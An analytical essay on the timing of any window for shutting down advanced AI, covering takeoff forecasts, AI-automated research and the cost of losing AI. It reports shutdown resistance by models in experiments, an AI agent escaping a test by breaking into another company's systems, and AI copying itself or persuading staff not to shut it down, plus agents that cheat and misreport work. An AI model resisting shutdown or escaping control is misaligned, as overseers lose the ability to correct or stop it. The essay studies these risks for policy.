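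| Doubling time (D) | Window when Kf/Kw = 4 | Usable window after 9 months of lags | Kf/Kw needed to act just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 15 months | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 6 months | −3 months | 8 |

With a doubling time of three months, people finish acting three months after the window closes. To act in time, they would need to shorten the lags to less than six months or move the thresholds further apart. They could move the thresholds by doubling Kf, for example by making the off-switch work against more capable systems, or by halving Kw, by accepting earlier evidence. Either change adds one doubling time to the window, which is a year when progress is slow but only three months when it is fast. Cutting a month from the lags gains a month at any speed, so shortening the lags becomes more valuable relative to moving the thresholds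 as progress speeds up.

If Kf is below Kw, the logarithm is negative and there is no window at any speed of progress. If the two scores are swapped, people lose the ability to shut the AI down 24 months before the justification arrives when D is 12, or six months before when D is 3. Slower progress would lengthen the period in which people can't stop the AI and don't yet know that they should, though it might still help if they used the extra time to move one of the thresholds.

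This result assumes that both thresholds depend only on capability, but dependence on AI is partly a matter of time. However good a tool is, people take time to rebuild their work around it. Suppose a country becomes too dependent to give up AI after 30 months of use, and the evidence of danger becomes convincing after three doublings of capability. If capability doubles every 12 months, the evidence arrives in month 36, six months too late. If it doubles every three months, the evidence arrives in month nine, with 21 months to spare. Faster progress can therefore open a window when slow adoption sets the deadline. The blogger Scott Alexander predicts something like this order of events in *My AI Opinions*, where he says superhuman AI will probably arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading. But fast progress also brings defensive power sooner, and the window closes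 at whichever deadline comes first.

### How well do the premises hold?

A more capable AI system could plausibly do more harm. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) builds a formal version of Collingridge's dilemma on this idea. It uses a standard chart from risk analysis that plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. As the possible death toll rises, society demands a higher standard of safety.

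That demand also justifies a shutdown sooner. With F at 0.8, C at 0.05 and H at 50 years of national output, a shutdown is warranted once p passes 0.125%. If H is ten times as large, the threshold falls to 0.0125%. Growing danger can therefore lower Kw, if people accept evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be as well as evidence that one is likely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an AI's danger depends on its autonomy, its access to outside systems and the surrounding safeguards, as well as its capability. A fairly limited AI can be hard to control if it is connected to important decisions, and a developer can make a very capable model much less dangerous by restricting what it can access.

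The link between capability and dependence is looser. People come to rely on the system they know and have built their routines around, which may not be the most capable one. According to a comment on *AI timelines and points of no return*, OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. Dependence also responds to policy. Hospitals that keep a fallback system, for example, can use a more capable agent without becoming more dependent on it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this point about the whole dilemma, which it treats as a product of human decisions and institutions that people can change, not as a universal constant.

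Defensive power is the most disputed part of the argument. Many writers assume that a capable AI would resist being shut down, usually on the grounds that an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh the benefit of staying on. A catastrophe would also set back many of the goals an AI might have. And an AI that prefers to keep running might still stop when told to, just as Thorstad's dog drops what it finds on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it.

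The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, all now more than a year old, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about how an AI would behave when a catastrophe was at stake.

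This criticism applies to only one source of defensive power. Copies of a model on stolen hardware keep running whether or not the model tends to resist shutdown. The owners of a profitable model can fight a shutdown in court, and an army that uses a model to guide missiles wants to keep it. Defensive power could therefore grow with capability even if every AI complied with requests to shut down.

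The argument depends mostly on the evidence of danger arriving late, which is hard to test in advance. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that waiting for proof of systemic failure "is precisely the Collingridge dilemma". It adds that the lack of a catastrophe so far may reflect the limited capability and reach of current systems rather than good safety methods. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a clean record, but it doesn't show that early warnings are impossible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people saw an AI escape from a test while they could still stop it.

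How convincing such an event is depends partly on the audience. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the breach as a reason to legislate, while Klonick took it to show how hype misleads regulators. Doubters can also say, often correctly, that a weak model's behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. Kw therefore depends on more than the technology, and it falls if researchers find better tests or if people agree in advance to act on evidence short of proof.

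### Does each new model bring a new window?

The most serious objection to the argument is that it treats "AI" as a single thing that becomes more dangerous and more necessary at the same time. The greatest danger is likely to come from the newest model, while most people depend on older ones. On the day a developer finishes training a model, F is high and C is close to zero, so even modest evidence of danger could justify a shutdown. The window may therefore reopen with every new model, however much the world has come to depend on AI in general.

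Even after release, customers who lose a new model can usually go back to the previous one, as Anthropic's could in June 2026. In the worked example, a shutdown that cost a heavily dependent country 0.3 years of output wasn't worth an expected saving of 0.2 years. If returning to the previous model cut that cost to a tenth, or 0.03 years, the same expected saving would easily justify the shutdown.

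Fast adoption can shorten this new window. When a company sells its models through one online service, customers can switch to the newest by changing a setting. The old model remains a good substitute only while customers use the new one for the same work. Once a hospital has redesigned its operations around something only the new model can do, or the developer has retired the old one, going back is much harder. If customers reach that stage in three months and the evidence of danger takes six, the window for shutting down the new model closes before anyone has grounds to do so.

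Leaked weights can close the window sooner, and rivals can have a similar effect by developing comparable models themselves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the danger is that criminals could use a capability, withdrawing one model may keep it from them for only a few months. Withdrawal does more good if the danger is a fault in that particular model, because a rival's model may not have the same fault.

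The developer may also come to depend on a model before anyone else has seen it. Its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, so the people best placed to shut it down may be among the first who would lose by doing so. If the model has a hidden fault, its work may also pass that fault on to its successor. To address this, Anthropic has adopted a rule that it waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. The rule keeps C low for a fortnight, which helps if tests can find the fault in that time but does little if the fault takes months to show.

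The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A delay before training happens before anyone can depend on the new model, but it has to be justified by general concern because there is no model to test yet.

All of this assumes that the older models are safe to go back to. If one training method has left the same fault in every model a developer runs, going back to the previous version won't help, and a shutdown would have to cover the developer's whole range. Customers may have spent years building their work around that range, and releasing another model doesn't make them any less dependent on it.

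## How quickly would the window pass?

If a shutdown becomes warranted at one level of capability and stops being feasible at a higher one, the window lasts as long as AI takes to get from the first level to the second. Forecasters study this as part of takeoff, the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. Their estimates range from days to decades, partly because they disagree and partly because they measure between different events.

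### How forecasters have timed takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Governments would have time to argue, legislate and correct their mistakes during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one they would have only what they had prepared beforehand. The scheme can't be used to predict which kind will occur.

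In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year for four years, several times faster than any sustained growth in the world economy so far. Everyone would see that growth before output first doubled within a year. But output is a late sign for anyone deciding on a shutdown, because a company that keeps its best AI for its own research adds little to world output, however capable the AI is.

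Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model offers a way to calculate the window's length. It combines the computing power that developers use for training with improvements in their software, and assumes that AI can do a growing share of the world's cognitive work as the combined total rises. Once AI can do part of the research, it speeds up improvements in chips and software, so the total rises faster. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Because this measure tracks what AI could do rather than how widely it is used, takeoff might finish while most hospitals and offices were still working in the old way.

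### When would progress feed on itself?

By 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth, at the research organisation Forethought, were asking the narrower question of whether AI that automates AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" through better software, without new chips. Chip factories take years to build, but a developer can use improved software in the next round of research almost at once. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Davidson and Eth.

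They first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. On one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. If expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's AI, the same chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

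More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries go first and people duplicate one another's work. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Economists often describe the growth of technology with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more or better researchers, so E rises in step with A. Putting that into the equation gives

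growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, holds steady at 1 and fades below it.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of improvement at today's pace takes five weeks.

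The acceleration comes late. The first three of the nine doublings take ten and a half months in total, and the last three take two months. This affects the length of the window, because the calculation with two thresholds assumed a constant doubling time. Suppose again that two doublings, here of software quality as a proxy for capability, separate the level at which a shutdown is warranted from the level at which it is infeasible. A window that opens at the start of the explosion then lasts nearly eight months, while one that opens after seven doublings lasts about five weeks.

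These results all depend on r, and the estimates of r are imprecise. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% ranges extend well below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, for example, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings then take more than six years, and the late window lasts over two years instead of five weeks. The estimates could be too high because the data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines. They could also be too low because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

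### How much AI research does AI already do?

The equation describes a world where AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

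That estimate could be off by a fair amount. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

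Some of the earlier acceleration came from a new technique, which can raise the pace of progress once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger speedup in researchers' work, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from developers using more computing power each year, so methods must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Faster work also uses up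 the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally say 12. In July, Kwa (2026) had estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output, though colleagues at METR disagreed.

Besides coding, research requires choosing experiments and interpreting their results, a skill that AI researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test could only describe experiments, and a fixed coding agent built and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

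Each model's score depended on how much chip time it needed, so a model that matched the expert's result in half the chip time would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading score among the 20 models tested doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Ignoring how long each attempt took, the quality of the leading models' final results doubled relative to the experts' every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models are reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of those answers is improving at the same rate as before. The two-threshold calculation could use either doubling time. Two doublings take 29 months on this measure and six on the other, though neither measures how dangerous a model is.

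TasteVal is also a limited test of originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the result reflects the 40-hour problems more than a gap between people and machines. The problems came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems that could be chance. Because the problems were given, the test can't measure whether a model would pick ones worth solving.

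For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought coming up with ideas would be harder to automate. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

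The split is hard to interpret. People inside the companies see unreleased systems, but their employers profit from high expectations. Academics told the interviewers that talk of an explosion could damage their reputations. The sample is also self-selected, since 25 of 182 invitees accepted. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

Better records would help more than more opinions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are working on. They report no new measurements. They write that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering and may not reflect what happens inside a company. Companies could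 already report staff numbers and the division of computing power fairly easily, but a government trying to find out whether a takeoff had begun would depend on their willingness to do so.

### The AI Futures Model

The best-known attempt to turn such evidence into dates is *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. An "automated coder" is good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

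The forecasters estimate how much "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software, each milestone needs. They also assume that AI speeds up research as it improves. For the automated coder milestone, they first based their estimate on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Because nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

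After coding is automated, taste becomes very important. If better taste leads quickly enough to still better taste, progress keeps speeding up with no extra chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the forecasting model, the probability of such a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on their one-chip problems.

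The group's forecasts have swung widely. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both forecasts came true, the two milestones would be less than a year apart.

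METR's finding surprised the forecasters. By their reading, AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several use data from Anthropic, so a mistake in that data would affect all of those.

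In a model this elaborate, it can also be hard to see how much depends on a single guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That forecast dates from February, before the recent evidence, but the criticism applies to any model as elaborate as the AI Futures Model.

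How quickly the window would pass depends more on the length of a takeoff than on its date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who proposed the test by output, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, expects superintelligence by 2030. These are all moderate takeoffs on Bostrom's scale.

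### What could slow it down?

AI research requires experiments that run on chips. In Cotra's calculation, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles overall progress, because other inputs limit the gain. Field and colleagues heard about limits on computing power in 11 of their 25 interviews, more than any other constraint they counted.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models and predict what will happen in large ones, they can run many experiments on a fixed stock of chips. If each new generation of models needs proportionally larger experiments, Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an explosion. They say that nobody yet has the data to tell which is true.

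Training runs also take time, currently three months or more, whereas the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months in the calculation with r above 1. Progress could keep that pace only if developers improved existing models without retraining them, or needed much less training to reach a given level. Human-written data may also run short, because the supply on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but in biology checking the answer may require laboratory work.

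Even superhuman AI might not speed up technology outside software very much if it had to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. But an AI would not need a new factory to copy itself to other machines, break into a network or talk an employee out of shutting it down. Physical limits could therefore delay many of the benefits of advanced AI by more than they delay the loss of our ability to shut it down.

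Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest case for slower change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to be slow in work where mistakes can do serious harm. They write that such work has "extremely strong safety-related speed limits," often enforced by regulators (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

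The AI Futures Project replies that people don't always respect those limits, and mentions a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. That example is a fair warning about companies that answer to no safety regulator, but it is little evidence about hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan have since turned to how reliable AI agents are, in a February 2026 paper written with four others. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite that paper as part of the evidence that current systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work.

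Slow adoption and fast research can happen together, because a hospital's approval process doesn't slow a developer that uses AI to design its next model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and Cotra is right about Anthropic, AI will become far more capable well before most important institutions have rebuilt their work around it.

### Fast and slow closure

When progress is fast, the window therefore tends to close because the AI becomes able to defend itself against shutdown. Slower progress gives people time to become too dependent on the AI to shut it down before it reaches that point.

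The table's inputs are invented for illustration, and the other figures are calculated from them. It assumes that evidence of danger becomes convincing a quarter of the way through a takeoff, and that defensive power makes a shutdown infeasible three-quarters of the way through. It also assumes that after 24 months people depend on the new systems so heavily that a shutdown would do more harm than good. The last column subtracts nine months for noticing the danger, deciding and acting.

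| Length of takeoff | Evidence convincing | Defensive power too great | Dependence too great | Window | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (fast) | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 24 | 2 months | −7 months |
| 2 years (moderate) | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 24 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10 years (slow) | Month 30 | Month 90 | Month 24 | None | None |

Slowing a takeoff lengthens the window only up to a point. With these figures, the window is longest, at 16 months, when the takeoff lasts 32 months. In longer takeoffs, dependence closes the window before defensive power does. If the takeoff lasts more than eight years, people become dependent before they have convincing evidence, so there is no window. An 18-month takeoff, which *AI 2027* implies at 65% of its pace, gives a nine-month window, and the lags take up all nine months.

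In the four-month case, hardly anyone outside the developer would suffer from a shutdown, because the hospitals would still be discussing whether to buy the new model. But a fast takeoff would probably happen largely inside the companies, so outsiders might not know there was anything to shut down. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

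Outside checks are slow by comparison. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. That conclusion came almost four months after the date it concerned, and the entire fast takeoff in the table takes four months.

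In the ten-year case, the off-switch still works long after people become unwilling to use it, as in the hospitals that had dismissed their human schedulers.

Slow closure is easier to reverse because it depends on how much harm a shutdown would do. In the worked example, a dependent country would lose 0.3 years of output in a shutdown. The shutdown wasn't warranted when the chance of catastrophe was 0.5%, but it would be once that chance passed 0.75%, provided it still had an 80% chance of working. Stronger evidence can reopen a window that dependence has closed, but not once copies of the AI are running beyond anyone's reach.

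The table is also too pessimistic about slow takeoffs in one respect, because it ties the evidence to capability alone. Accidents and near misses also accumulate with time and use, so people would see far more of them over ten years than in four months. If they added up to convincing evidence by month 12 instead of month 30, the slow takeoff would have a 12-month window too.

The same precaution can add years to the window in a slow takeoff and nothing in a fast one. If the hospitals kept a safe fallback, so that dependence never closed the window, the window in the ten-year takeoff would last five years, from month 30 to month 90. The window in the four-month takeoff would still last two months. In that faster case, cutting the lags from nine months to one would leave one month to act.

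AI progress could change speed. People might spend several years building their work around fairly safe AI and then face a takeoff lasting months. Unless they could safely go back to older models, they would be as dependent on AI in this fast takeoff as they would be in a slow one.

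## How much would be lost without AI?

Dependence on AI increases the harm a shutdown would do (C in the cost-benefit rule) and can close the window while the off-switch still works. The number of users, which people often use to judge dependence, can be misleading. Millions of people could use a chatbot every day to polish their emails and lose very little if it disappeared, while a hospital group could have to cancel operations without a scheduling agent that only a dozen staff ever deal with.

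The loss depends on whether something else can do the job and how long it takes to switch. Another company's agent might schedule operations just as well, but only after the hospitals' IT staff had connected it to the booking system and tested it. The loss also depends on whether the people who used to do the work are still on staff and remember how. A hospital that had kept its schedulers would face a morning of disruption, but one that had dismissed them a year ago would have to find and train new ones.

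### An hour, a week and a year

A longer outage causes greater losses, but the losses aren't proportional to its length. Suppose the hospitals perform 1,000 operations in a five-day week. If the agent stops for an hour, staff put off the bookings and catch up by the evening. If it stops for longer and nobody has prepared, the hospitals lose all of the first week's operations. After that, managers restore half of the operations using spreadsheets and telephones, and newly hired schedulers bring the hospitals steadily back to normal over the next 12 weeks.

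The table shows the total operations lost in that case and in two others. In one, a rival company's agent takes over after one working day. In the other, the hospitals can't find anyone to hire, so they stay at half capacity. All the inputs are invented.

| Length of outage | Rival agent ready in a day | Schedulers hired over 12 weeks | Nobody to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A week | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
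| Four weeks | 200 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| A year | 200 | 4,000 | 26,500 |

Over four weeks, it makes little difference whether trained schedulers exist, because hiring them takes longer than that. Only a substitute that is nearly ready reduces the loss much. Over a year, the loss is more than six times as large if there is nobody to hire as it is if schedulers can be hired. Whether people can still do the work therefore matters much more for a permanent ban than for a month's pause.

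Some systems can't safely be shut down for even an hour. If an agent were adjusting drug doses or balancing a power grid, shutting it down could harm patients or customers within minutes unless something else took over automatically.

Users also seldom know at the start how long an outage will last. The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models lasted nearly three weeks, until the US government lifted the restrictions, which ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) called a "weekslong ban". A customer will wait if it expects the service back tomorrow but start hiring if it expects to lose it for a year, and a wrong guess can leave it with either unfinished work or staff it doesn't need.

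### Who uses AI now?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 21% of firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026.

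Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Your AI Reference (2026), summarising the same survey, gives a rate of 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. It puts the information sector highest, at 39.7%, and finance and insurance at 33.9%. Because large firms employ so many people, the share is considerably higher when measured by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

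Surveying workers gives an even higher figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms with a November 2025 survey of individuals, in which about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably use chatbots without their managers knowing, or in ways their managers don't think worth reporting.

The growth in firms' AI use is harder to measure than its current level. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in any business function, such as accounting or marketing. Comparing figures from before and after the change therefore overstates the growth.

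The Anthropic Economic Index covers how people use one company's models. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic began sampling often enough to follow usage hour by hour, and added a survey of users. If Claude wrote a discharge letter for a doctor, the transcript can't show whether the doctor could have written it in five minutes. The hourly data might help a little here, because a surge of requests after an outage would suggest that people had put their work off rather than done it another way.

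In software, the figures are much higher. Chan and colleagues reported that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026. Outside the company, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million saved changes to public code tagged with Claude as co-author, made by about 185,000 people over 13 months. These numbers measure how much code AI helped to write, not how much would be lost without it. An engineer who lets Claude write everything may still be able to write it by hand, only more slowly, or may no longer understand the program well enough to change it.

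None of these sources covers what people would do if the AI stopped. The Census survey counts a firm as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or an agent runs the warehouse. The AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder comes closer, because it depends on what a company would give up to keep its AI. A business survey could use the same idea by asking managers how much of last month's work they could have done without AI, and at what cost.

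*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the closest thing to such a test on a national scale. It linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in the affected occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study found no detectable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had reorganized the work but kept their workers, as if the hospital in the earlier example had started using the agent and kept its schedulers. This was in late 2024, before agents could do long tasks on their own.

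### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Surveys can only suggest how people would cope without AI, but economists could study what happened when Italy lost access to ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. Economists could compare changes in Italy with changes over the same days in countries that still had ChatGPT. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all the countries alike.

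The best-known result is that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban, since Italians' use of tools for evading internet blocks rose at once.

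The halving applies only to releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an ordinary day about 2.4% of them released something, and during those two days the figure fell by 1.2 percentage points. There was no statistically significant change in broader measures of their output, or in any measure for users who listed no affiliation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in the four working days before and after the ban. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made many mistakes in early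 2023, and beginners may have spent more time fixing them than the tool saved.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a larger loss over a longer period. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Without ChatGPT, the Italians' coding activity fell by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most output, which contradicts the shorter study. The difference in length might explain the conflict, because programmers can spend a few days finishing work they have already started, but over a month the lack of help begins to slow new work. Both studies count activity on public projects, so neither shows whether the code was any good or how company teams fared.

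In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign ones who covered the same firms. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate.

Italy's ChatGPT ban is still the cleanest natural experiment on withdrawal, but it is weak evidence about the effects of losing frontier AI today. Italians could still use GitHub's Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and guides to evading the ban appeared online. ChatGPT was four months old, so hardly anyone had reorganised a business around it. The ban shows that people lose little when they lose one new tool and have several others. This is reassuring about shutting down a single model soon after its release, but much less so about shutting down a developer's whole range after years of use.

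### Outages and a week without chatbots

Outages happen without warning and affect everyone at once, so they also make good, if short, experiments. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting two hours on average, and puts the fall at about 10% of normal volume. Another account from SMU, the authors' university, puts it at about 6%. The fall began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that traders used ChatGPT to digest news before deciding what to do. If they had used it to place trades, an outage would have stopped them immediately.

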